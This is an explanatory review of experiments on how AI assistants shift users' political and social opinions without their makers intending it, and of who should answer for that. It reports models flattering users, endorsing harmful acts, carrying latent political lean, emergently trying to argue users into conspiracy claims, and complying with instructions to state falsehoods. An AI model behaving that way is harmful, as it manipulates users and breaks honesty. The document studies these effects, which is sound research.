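# Accountability for opinion shifts that no one at an AI company intended

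## What counts as an unintended opinion shift

Experiments have found that using AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can change what people think about political and social questions. Sometimes somebody wants that, as when a campaign tells an assistant to argue its case, but it can also happen when nobody has asked for it. Here, an opinion shift means a measured change in a person's stated view caused by using an AI system. It is unintended when the company behind the system did not set out to produce it.

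Suppose a person asks a chatbot for a neutral summary of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The summary is accurate, but the person comes away thinking a little better of strikes than they would have after reading Wikipedia. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, ran a very similar experiment with summaries of the strike and of a 1968 student protest. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers of ordinary summaries by GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for readers of Wikipedia.

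Researchers judge whether a tenth of a point is a lot by using an effect size, written *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of individual answers. Here *d* was 0.14, so the summaries moved the average by about a seventh of the usual spread. By convention, 0.2 counts as small. If answers follow a bell curve and we pick one reader from each group at random, the one who read the chatbot's summary will be the more liberal of the two about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if the summaries had no effect. Nobody could notice a shift that small in themselves. Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, said in Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) that the effects are modest "but could compound" in people who use chatbots often. This is a conjecture, since the participants read each summary only once.

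### Who makes an assistant, and how

Several groups of people have a hand in any one answer, most of them long before the user types anything.

The provider, the company that trains the model, begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the testing report published with those models, lists the sources as public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. The people who wrote the web pages were not thinking of an assistant, but Anthropic's staff decided what to collect and what to filter out.

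Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure. Staff first train the model on ideal answers written by humans or existing models. Next, the model produces answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI sets their relative weights. Some of the judgements come from people outside the companies. Anthropic uses crowd workers to select preferred answers, and OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users, so a person who gives a thumbs-up to the more pleasant reply slightly influences what later users get.

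Providers also write down their aims, Anthropic in its constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets out whose instructions take priority when those of OpenAI, a developer and a user conflict. Much of the Model Spec consists of defaults, meaning what the model should do when nobody has stated a preference. The strike summary was a default answer, because nobody had told the model to take a side.

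After training, a model can be given a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before the user's first message. The deployer, whoever puts the model into a product, can write one. Anthropic is the deployer on its own chat site, and its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains that the system prompt there asks for balance on politics. Customers who build on Claude through its programming interface don't have to ask for the same balance, and can configure it to reflect their own values as long as they follow the usage policy.

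Two more things can influence an answer when the user asks a question. Many assistants search the web, so the people who wrote the pages they find can affect the reply. Some assistants also keep a memory of the user. *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter* (Badouard, 2026), an essay on French voters and chatbots, lists past conversations, the personal details users share and the wording of the question among the things that shape an answer. Two people who type the same words may therefore get different replies.

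### Three routes to a shift

An assistant can shift opinions unintentionally when it helps someone write. A person drafting an email or a post may ask only for help with wording, but the assistant's wording may favour a side, and the writer may come to hold the view it expresses. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) cites research by Jakesch and colleagues as showing that biased AI-generated text can shape attitudes on controversial issues, often without people's awareness. The text may also affect its readers, including people who have never used the assistant. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment that looked for such effects by having 7,996 readers rate their agreement with political propositions before and after reading human or AI paragraphs.

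The route in the strike case is latent lean, a tendency, acquired in training, for default answers to favour one political side. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature and reports that most larger models lean slightly left on average, though the same model may stand further right on immigration and further left on reproductive rights. A lean can affect which facts an answer includes or leaves out, even when the answer states no opinion. It can reach a large audience because many search engines now display AI summaries among their results. In the experiment behind *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), participants who saw such a summary ended up closer to its stance than participants who saw none. The researchers had chosen the stance, so this was an instructed slant. The experiment is evidence that a slanted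 summary can shift readers' attitudes, but it does not show how slanted ordinary summaries are.

Another source of unintended shifts is sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as siding with the view a user has stated or hinted at, even where the facts or good judgement point the other way. This includes echoing a user's ideological position on a contestable claim. Sycophancy has no political direction of its own, because it follows the user. A supporter of strikes reads that they get results, while an opponent reads that they wreck businesses. If a hundred supporters each move five points up a 100-point scale and a hundred opponents each move five points down, the average stays the same but the two camps end up ten points further apart. Comparing group averages, which is how Shu and colleagues caught the latent lean, would miss this change. Researchers have to look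 at how extreme and how certain people become, and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which both increased.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests that blaming human raters for liking flattery is too simple. Across three collections of human ratings, the answers people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average, ties were common, and the biggest margins often came where agreeing with the user was the right thing to do.

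### Influence, manipulation and improvement

Influence covers any effect on what a person thinks, including the effect of good evidence. Manipulation is an accusation about how the effect came about. Philosophers disagree over what makes influence manipulative, though many look for something hidden, or something that gets around a person's own judgement. Ghosh and colleagues write that chatbots "manipulate the opinions and worldviews of their users" through embedded bias and agreeableness, which goes further than the evidence. An accurate summary with a slightly favourable emphasis influences its reader, but it takes a separate argument to show that it manipulates them.

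Persuasive style is different from an opinion shift. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated everyday conversations with five models and found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 human comments on the same Reddit posts. The list of techniques is broad, which makes the contrast less striking. The most common was logical appeal, present in 68.9% of the models' replies, and encouragement also counts. By that standard, a decent explanation of how vaccines work is persuasion, and perhaps it is. Because the conversations were simulated, the study could measure how assistants write but not whether real users changed their opinions.

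A shift can also be an improvement. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) covers 41,331 summaries of news articles by the AI features of three web browsers. The summaries were broadly accurate and had less political bias and negative emotion than the originals. If a reader's opinion moves because a summary left out a newspaper's slant, that is still a shift, but arguably one for the better. In the experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers told ChatGPT to talk people out of economic misconceptions and towards the consensus of academic economists. That persuasion was deliberate, but many people would welcome the result.

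The OECD's *AI Chatbot Biases Influence Public Political Opinions* (2026) is an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor and does not represent its official views. It classes the shift in the strike study as harm to communities because researchers measured it, but a measured shift is not necessarily harmful. Shu and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia, and if the Wikipedia articles tilted the other way, the chatbot's readers may have moved towards a balanced view. The experiment cannot show whether they did, and, as Anthropic concedes in its account of testing Claude, there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias" to judge by.

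### Four degrees of company involvement

The word "unintended" lumps together companies in very different positions.

At one end are cases where the company chose the tendency. Shu and colleagues recall that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced racist and antisemitic posts after a change to its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims. The company chose to loosen the instructions, but it is less clear whether anybody wanted those particular posts. Companies can also choose balance. Anthropic, for example, has trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal.

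A company may instead know of a tendency and leave it in place. Before releasing Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic found that the underlying model complied more often than its recent predecessors with system prompts that asked for false statements, where the harm seemed low. It reported the weakness and released the models. Nobody measured an opinion shift in that case, but a deployer who wanted to change users' opinions could exploit the weakness. Sycophancy can also be a known tendency of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 calls it "markedly improved" over the previous version. A company that measures a tendency closely enough to report an improvement cannot easily claim that it didn't know about what remains.

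In other cases the company could have foreseen the problem but never checked for it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. Staff had been discussing the risk for some time, but OpenAI later admitted that none of its pre-launch tests tracked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the scores were good and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post published before it admitted the gap in its tests, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

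Finally, there are tendencies that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on about a thousand factual arguments on harmless topics, then tested it on simulated users without telling it to persuade. Attempts to argue users into conspiracy claims rose from 23% of cases to 59%, and attempts on plainly harmful claims rose from zero to 4%. The study measured only attempts, and no human beliefs were at stake. A developer who only wanted a better debating tutor would have had little reason to expect these attempts, although other researchers had already shown in 2025 that narrow training can lead to harmful behaviour elsewhere. Each published result of this kind reduces what later developers can reasonably call unforeseeable.

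An opinion shift is unintended if the company did not choose to cause it, but the right response depends on what the company knew or could have known. If it knew the model had a tendency to shift opinions, it should justify releasing the model with that tendency. If it never tested for one, it can be faulted for not testing. If nobody could have known, blaming the company for the release seems misplaced, but it is fair to expect the company to monitor the model's effects afterwards and correct any problems it finds.

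### What an accountability claim has to establish

To hold a company accountable for an opinion shift, one must establish five things: that opinions changed, that the assistant caused the change, where the assistant's tendency came from, what the company intended or knew, and who must answer for it. Evidence for one seldom helps establish the next, as the strike case shows.

Opinions did move there, at least on a questionnaire filled in right after reading, but that doesn't show that the change lasts. Badouard points out that since the work of Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld in the 1950s, sociologists of the media have kept finding that people take their opinions mainly from those around them, and that the media influence them indirectly. A slightly more favourable view of strikes may therefore fade after a reader talks with family.

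The evidence is strongest that the assistant caused the difference, because people were randomly assigned which text to read. Causation is much harder to show outside an experiment, because people who consult chatbots about politics differ from people who don't, and they also read and hear other things.

The experiment gives only a hint of where the lean came from. The researchers were in effect the deployer, because they wrote a system prompt telling GPT-4o to act as a "historian and teacher". The liberal framing persisted under a simpler prompt, so the assigned role probably didn't cause it. This suggests that the lean came from training, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the pretraining text, the raters and the reward signals.

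We also can't learn what OpenAI meant or knew from an experiment on readers; that takes documents. In the Model Spec, the company promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI argues in a post that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature", and by that standard a political lean is a bug. A published aim is decent evidence of what a company intends but poor evidence of what it knows, though OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that breaks its rules.

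Who is responsible for an unintended opinion shift is a moral and legal question that no measurement will settle. The people who wrote the training text, the raters, the provider, the deployer and the user all contributed something, but contributing is not enough to make someone responsible. Someone who wrote an old web page about strikes, for example, had no say in how it was later used. The provider picked the data, weighted the rewards and decided which tests to run before release, so it is the obvious first candidate, unless a deployer has written its own partisan system prompt.

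## Experiments with slanted assistants and with ordinary ones

In most experiments on AI and opinion, researchers choose a side for the assistant to take. This is a sensible way to test whether a slanted assistant can change people's opinions, because a strong slant makes an effect easier to detect. But the researchers intended the slant, so these experiments provide only indirect evidence of unintended persuasion. To observe it directly, researchers have to let the assistant answer as it normally would and measure whether people's opinions change.

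Experiments in which researchers tell an assistant to take a side are still useful for understanding unintended slant. A reader can't tell whether a phrase favours strikes because a researcher told the model to favour them or because of something the model picked up in training, so the phrase presumably has the same effect either way.

### When researchers choose the side

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, called accidental persuasion "latent persuasion". In ordinary persuasion, someone composes a message for an audience. A language model may instead produce some opinions more often than others, which makes those opinions easier to write, much as a pre-ticked box makes one choice easier than the rest. The model could be opinionated by accident, and even its developers might not notice.

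The experiment used a model that the researchers had deliberately made opinionated. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had a writing assistant running on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions told it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. One instruction at the top didn't stop the model from agreeing with writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second one just before the writer's latest sentence.

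The assistant changed what people wrote (*d* = 0.5) more than what they thought. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote without an assistant. Across all the survey answers, the favourable assistant shifted opinions by *d* = 0.22, and the critical assistant shifted them the other way by *d* = 0.19. Convenience explains some of the gap between posts and opinions, since people who finished quickly wrote the most slanted posts.

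Several of the same researchers joined Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University for a larger test, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. It included two experiments with 2,582 participants in all. The team preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data.

In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote an essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, and some received suggestions of about 24 words at a time from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had programmed to favour testing. A third group read the assistant's arguments as a plain list and then wrote without help. Afterwards, the people with the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position, on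 a 1-to-5 scale, than those who wrote unaided. The list shifted opinions less, so something about writing with the assistant must add to the effect of the information alone.

It is less clear what causes these shifts. Around 30% of the participants with an assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. Perhaps a rejected suggestion still influences the next sentence. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism, but suggested that people may adjust their stated attitude to fit what they have just written, infer their opinion from it, or just have the assistant's arguments at the front of their minds. These effects would probably differ in how long they last. New arguments soon displace old ones, whereas someone who has concluded from their own essay that they oppose the death penalty may go on opposing it.

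The first experiment compared groups only at the end, so it couldn't show how far any individual had moved. In the second, with 1,097 people, the researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks before the writing task. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, some with suggestions from GPT-4 that had a liberal or conservative slant, depending on the topic. Those with the assistant moved from their earlier positions towards its side, while those without it didn't move.

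Conversation can have similar effects. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to talk to a version of GPT-3.5 instructed to be liberal or conservative, or to a neutral version. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They submitted a budget, discussed it with the assistant and then submitted a final version. Democrats who talked to the conservative assistant cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal assistant cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Both groups moved against their own party's usual preferences, after conversations that averaged about five exchanges.

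The assistants in that study used much the same persuasive techniques whichever side they were on, but they brought up different topics. The conservative one emphasized the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one emphasized a more equal society. An unintended slant can also work through emphasis, which is a reason to think we can learn something about it from experiments with instructed slant.

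### Whether a warning helps

The simplest remedy for an assistant that may be slanted is to tell people so. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this in their second experiment by warning some participants before they wrote and debriefing others straight afterwards. Neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift in participants' opinions.

Part of the problem may be that people don't notice the slant. Roughly three-quarters of the participants with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, only 10% of participants noticed an imbalance when the assistant's suggestions supported their view, compared with 30% when the suggestions opposed it.

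Noticing an assistant's bias may not protect people from it either. In the study by Fisher and colleagues, 54% of those with a slanted assistant recognised the bias, and it seems to have influenced them about as much as the others. This evidence is limited because only about a hundred people spotted the bias, which the researchers say may be too few to reveal a difference, and because people who spot a bias probably differ in other ways from people who don't.

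One warning made ChatGPT somewhat less persuasive in the experiment where it tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) first told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party those participants opposed, and showed them a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians. People who saw this warning moved 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4, 28% less than the 1.20 points for people who saw no warning. They also wrote more and argued back more. A milder message, which mentioned bias in general and added that AI companies try to correct it, had a smaller effect.

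The results are compatible if the content of a warning matters. Warning people that an assistant may be biased is a way of telling them to be careful, and most people probably think they already are. If they are told that it belongs to the other party, they see it as an opponent. Participants in a debate can also answer back, while the people in the autocomplete study were busy with their own essays.

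Even the partisan warning left nearly three-quarters of the opinion shift in place. It also made people more resistant to an assistant arguing for the consensus among economists, so a provider that used such warnings against slant would also make its users harder to correct. The usual disclaimer looks even weaker. Williams-Ceci's team tested wording similar to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and people remained just as easy to influence, Science News reports. A company that cites its disclaimer in response to complaints about slant is therefore relying on a measure that didn't work in testing.

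### When nobody chooses the side

The budget study contains an accidental test of an ordinary assistant. In its other task, participants asked about obscure policies. Liberals tend to support two of these, multifamily housing and the Lacey Act of 1900, which bans trade in illegally taken wildlife. On these two policies, the *neutral* assistant moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left, so far that the liberal assistant had no further effect. The neutral assistant may not have been slanted, though, since it declined to take a side on 76% of the items in a political quiz. Nobody in the experiment learned about the policies without an assistant, and people who learn that a law protects wildlife may like it better regardless of the source.

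In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied unintended influence on voters. In May and June 2024, when Joe Biden was still running for re-election, they had 695 registered American voters discuss Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. Another 240 wrote down their thoughts without a model. All three models favoured Biden, though nobody had told them which candidate to favour. Participants divided 100 points between the candidates, and after five exchanges the average for Biden had risen from 50.8 to 52.4. Compared with the people who only wrote, the gain was between 1.5 and 2.3 points, depending on the model.

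In the paper's more striking result, Biden's lead in the sample widened from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, or from 5 votes to 32. Sixteen undecided voters who moved to Biden account for more than half of that change. The difference is real, but a handful of people could have made it look much larger or smaller.

A bigger problem is the system prompt, which told the models to lead the discussion, include their own "subjective thoughts" on the candidates' policies in every reply, and keep the instruction secret. The researchers say they wanted a livelier conversation, and they never asked for persuasion. But an assistant told to express political opinions isn't giving default answers, even if nobody has dictated the opinions. The experiment shows what happens when a deployer tells a model to share opinions and its training determines which way those opinions lean.

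Among undecided voters in the study, more pro-Biden replies were associated with larger shifts toward Biden, as one would expect. But Llama 3, the most pro-Biden of the three models, had the least effect on Trump supporters, some of whom complained that the model sounded like a Democrat. This deserves more research because, if the pattern holds up, a mild lean may persuade opponents more than a strong one does. A provider that reduces a model's lean without removing it could then make the model more persuasive to people who disagree with that lean.

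Shu and colleagues came closer to testing default answers, using summaries of the Seattle strike and the student protests of 1968. They recruited 1,912 people to resemble the US population and randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of summary: Wikipedia's, GPT-4o's ordinary ones, or GPT-4o's with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. To produce the framed summaries, they gave the model opinions from survey data and had it write as someone who held them. After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The researchers averaged the answers across both events.

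GPT-4o's liberal summaries put readers to the left of Wikipedia's readers by a *d* of 0.28. The summaries it wrote with no political instruction had about half that effect, at 0.14, and its conservative summaries put readers to the right by 0.13.

When the researchers looked separately at liberals, moderates and conservatives, however, the ordinary summaries had no statistically significant effect on any of them. This is partly because the groups were small. With about 480 readers for each kind of summary and a third of them in each camp, I roughly calculate that a true shift of a tenth of a point would reach significance in any one camp only about a quarter of the time. But the researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis, which compares the evidence for an effect with the evidence for none, and it moderately favoured no effect in each camp. An effect can't be absent from all three camps and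 present overall, unless chance put more liberals among the chatbot's readers. Either the effect is real and the separate tests were too weak to detect it, or the overall result is partly due to chance, and only repeating the experiment could show which.

Another difficulty is that both events were left-wing protests. A livelier text about strikers might make readers more sympathetic to them whatever the text's politics, and this would register on the scale as a liberal shift. The researchers had GPT-4o summarise other events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, and found liberal framing there too, but they measured opinions only after people read about the strike and the student protests. They also did not test readers on summaries written without the "historian and teacher" instruction.

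Wikipedia may also be slanted, so it is a doubtful baseline. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tested models with almost no system prompt and instead compared the opinion shifts with those of people who took part in organised deliberation.

GPT-4o also shifted people's views on feminism when it had no instruction to take a side. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain to rate whether feminism has not gone far enough (0) or has gone too far (10), before and after a spoken conversation of about ten minutes with the model. A control group recorded a short statement of their own views instead. With no instruction to take a side, the model left people 0.37 points closer to "not far enough" than the control group. The shift was 0.96 points when the researchers told the model to argue that feminism has not gone far enough. When they told it to argue the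 opposite, people moved 0.38 points towards "too far".

Flattery doesn't explain the default result. If the assistant had only echoed people, critics of feminism would have become surer of their views. Instead, the people who started out disagreeing with the model's tendency moved towards it most. The researchers concede that feminism carries strong social approval, so some people may have given the answer they thought they ought to give. Thinking about the subject may also have changed people's opinions, since ten minutes of conversation involves much more of it than a short recording does.

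Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) originally reported in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* that people who discussed an issue with a chatbot were up to five percentage points more likely to share its view, even when the conversation was only meant to inform. For a later version of the paper, they preregistered a stricter test with 1,523 Americans and newer models. This test, the most demanding of these experiments, found that chatbots had no effect on opinions by default.

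Each participant considered four proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, the researchers randomly decided whether the participant would first talk to a model for three minutes, and which model. They had measured the political leaning of dozens of models on each issue and chosen those furthest to the left and to the right. In some conversations they told the model to argue for its side, and in others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

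People who talked to a model that was behaving naturally were no more likely to take its side (odds ratio 0.98, where 1 means no effect; 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.17). Telling the models to argue raised the effect by 10.6 percentage points. The 3.5-point effect that the paper reports for chatbots "on average" combines both kinds of conversation and comes entirely from the models told to argue.

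Among people who talked to left-leaning models, there was probably no effect as large as the one in the strike study, though there could have been a smaller one. A common approximation converts *d* into an odds ratio by multiplying it by π/√3, about 1.81, and taking the exponential. The strike study's 0.14 becomes 1.29. A leftward shift of that size would have appeared as an odds ratio of 1/1.29, or 0.78, for choosing the conservative side. The actual odds ratio was 0.99, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.19.

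Only half of the natural conversations ended on the side that the model supposedly favoured, compared with 60% of the instructed ones. The researchers had established each model's side mainly by having it play a voter and answer survey questions with a single word. A lean that appears in one-word answers may barely show in three minutes of chat about gun control, leaving little to shift anyone's opinion. If so, the null result is good news about how models talk, but it doesn't show that people resist a slant when they meet one.

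Part of the explanation may be that Americans have made up their minds about guns and taxes, whereas few have strong feelings about a strike in 1919. But the voice study found a shift on feminism, which most people in Britain have heard of.

### How the sizes compare

Comparing effects across experiments can mislead, because each used its own questions, models and participants. Three of the studies allow a fairer comparison because they ran ordinary and instructed assistants side by side.

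| Study | No side assigned | Side assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues (five-point scale) | 0.10 to the left | 0.21 to the left, or 0.11 to the right |
| Frantzi and colleagues (eleven-point scale) | 0.37 towards "not far enough" | 0.96 towards "not far enough", or 0.38 towards "too far" |
| Aldahoul and colleagues (support for a proposal) | No detectable effect | 10.6 percentage points more than with no side assigned |

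The default effect was about half as large as the instructed one in the strike study, about two-fifths as large in the voice study, and indistinguishable from zero in the last. (These fractions use the instruction that pointed the same way as the default.)

In the first two studies, whether the model looks worse at arguing the conservative side depends on the comparison group. It looks worse in the table, which uses Wikipedia's readers and people who talked to nobody. Measured from the ordinary assistant's results instead, the conservative instruction moved people 0.21 points in the strike study, compared with about 0.1 for the liberal instruction. In the voice study the figures are 0.75 and 0.59. We should expect this if the ordinary assistant already leans left, because a liberal instruction then adds less, while a conservative one must first cancel the lean. However, Frantzi and colleagues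 found that GPT-4o argued less well for "too far". It hedged more, and it engaged with the stated reasons of only 24.5% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 82.7% when it argued for "not far enough".

Deliberate persuasion can shift opinions much more. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, people who saw no warning moved by 0.84 standard deviations, six times the default effect in the strike study. The comparison somewhat overstates ChatGPT's persuasiveness, partly because ChatGPT had the consensus of economists on its side. The researchers also picked participants who held a misconception fairly firmly, and people picked for a firm answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if nothing happened in between. The experiment had no group without a conversation to show how much of the movement this explains. It seems unlikely to explain most of it, and the 10.6-point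 gap in the study by Aldahoul and colleagues, which did have such a group, supports the same conclusion.

Even a small effect can be worth worrying about. Political scientists cited by Aldahoul and colleagues estimate that the average campaign advertisement moves vote choice by 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points, and campaigns pay a great deal for that. Naaman told Science News that flipping an election takes only "20,000 people in Pennsylvania", though those people would have to hold their new views until polling day.

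### After the first conversation

All of these experiments measured opinions in the same session as the reading, writing or talking. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also questioned people weeks before the writing task, but those earlier answers don't show how long the effect lasts.

Other evidence on whether such shifts last is mixed. Potter and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 talked people out of conspiracy theories and the change persisted for more than two months. That persuasion was deliberate and tailored to beliefs that people cared about, whereas a slightly favourable emphasis in a history summary gives a reader much less to remember. Aldahoul and colleagues expect the effect of a single conversation to fade within days or weeks, as the effects of advertisements usually do, but add that people return to the same assistant repeatedly, which could renew the effect.

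The effect of repeated conversations depends on how much of the shift in opinion fades between them. Suppose that each conversation moves someone by 0.1 points on a five-point scale, and that half of the accumulated shift fades before the next. The total then levels off at 0.2 points, which is the single shift divided by the fraction that fades. If only a tenth fades each time, the total approaches a full point, enough to turn a moderate into someone who is somewhat liberal. None of the experiments measured that fraction. Later conversations may also have less effect than the first, because the user has already met the arguments. To measure these effects, an experiment would have to assign people to different assistants for weeks and question them repeatedly.

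Another limitation is that most of these results concern older models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). OpenAI had retired GPT-4o by the time the voice study appeared. The one experiment that found no default effect, by Aldahoul and colleagues, used more recent models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3. That study also differed from the others in its topics and method, so it does not establish that newer models have stopped shifting opinions. A result about GPT-4o can support a complaint about that product, which many people used in 2024 and 2025, but it is weak evidence against what OpenAI offers now.

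These experiments also can't show why a model leaned, because none of them varied its training. When Yale University announced the Seattle strike study, Karell said that Wikipedia is open about how people edit its entries, while the development of chatbots is opaque. Anyone who suspects that a Wikipedia article on the strike is slanted can look up who wrote each sentence and what other editors said about it. To find out where GPT-4o's framing came from, an outsider would need access to its training data and to earlier versions of the model, and OpenAI controls that access.

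## Experiments with assistants that agree too readily

An assistant that agrees with everyone could push each user further toward the view they already hold, moving people on opposite sides further apart, and some experiments suggest that it does. But in the broadest test so far, people who consulted an ordinary assistant ended up closer together than people who consulted nobody, even though the assistant mostly argued for whatever they already favoured. Both results are probably right, because the researchers compared their assistants with different things.

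### How often ordinary assistants agree

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models thousands of texts in which people described something they had done or might do. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 percentage points higher. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

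The paper's headline result is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This seems to be an average of gaps in percentage points, since the forum used for comparison affirmed none of the posts and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. The rates for advice and harmful acts also leave out replies that took no clear side. The median model took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice.

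How much a model agrees depends partly on how the user phrases a message and on their past conversations. Britain's AI Security Institute gave three models the same content as a question or as a statement, and found almost no sycophancy in the answers to questions. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that overly agreeable advice tended to become more common when models were given the chat histories of people who had sent an average of 90 queries. Researchers at Penn State report that models mirror a user's politics more when they can accurately infer those politics from the conversation. Most experiments on people start with no chat history, so they may understate how much a model agrees with a regular user.

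### Quarrels and gun control

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an assistant that either took their side or disapproved. On a seven-point scale, those whose assistant took their side rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the others did, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The gaps were larger, up to 2.04 and 1.45 points, when people only imagined being in a quarrel and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, half of those whose assistant had agreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those whose assistant had disapproved.

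Nobody in these experiments received neutral advice or went without advice, so the 1.04-point gap could mean that agreement made people surer, that disapproval made them doubt themselves, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing comparison and explain that people often took neutral replies as tacit approval.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on political attitudes. In one, described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans chatted with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the default model, some with a version told to validate their views, and some with a version told to challenge them. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

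*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating version made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging version made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than the control group's. Ordinary GPT-4o did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, which surprised the researchers.

The choice of comparison matters a lot here. If the researchers had compared only the validating and challenging versions, as Cheng's team did, they would have found a gap of nearly five points, with almost half of it coming from the version that challenged people.

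A later experiment tested the effects of flattery and facts separately. Assistants that gave only facts supporting the user's view made attitudes more extreme than assistants that gave facts for the other side. When assistants gave no facts, the experiment found no difference in extremity between validating people and disagreeing with them. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. An assistant that stopped flattering people could therefore still make their opinions more extreme through the facts it selects.

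### Thirty decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had about 1,500 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of 30 that earlier researchers had assembled. The decisions included sharing $3 with a stranger, forecasting the stock market and judging a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions straight away and others after spending about three minutes with an assistant running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The assistant was either an ordinary one or one told to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

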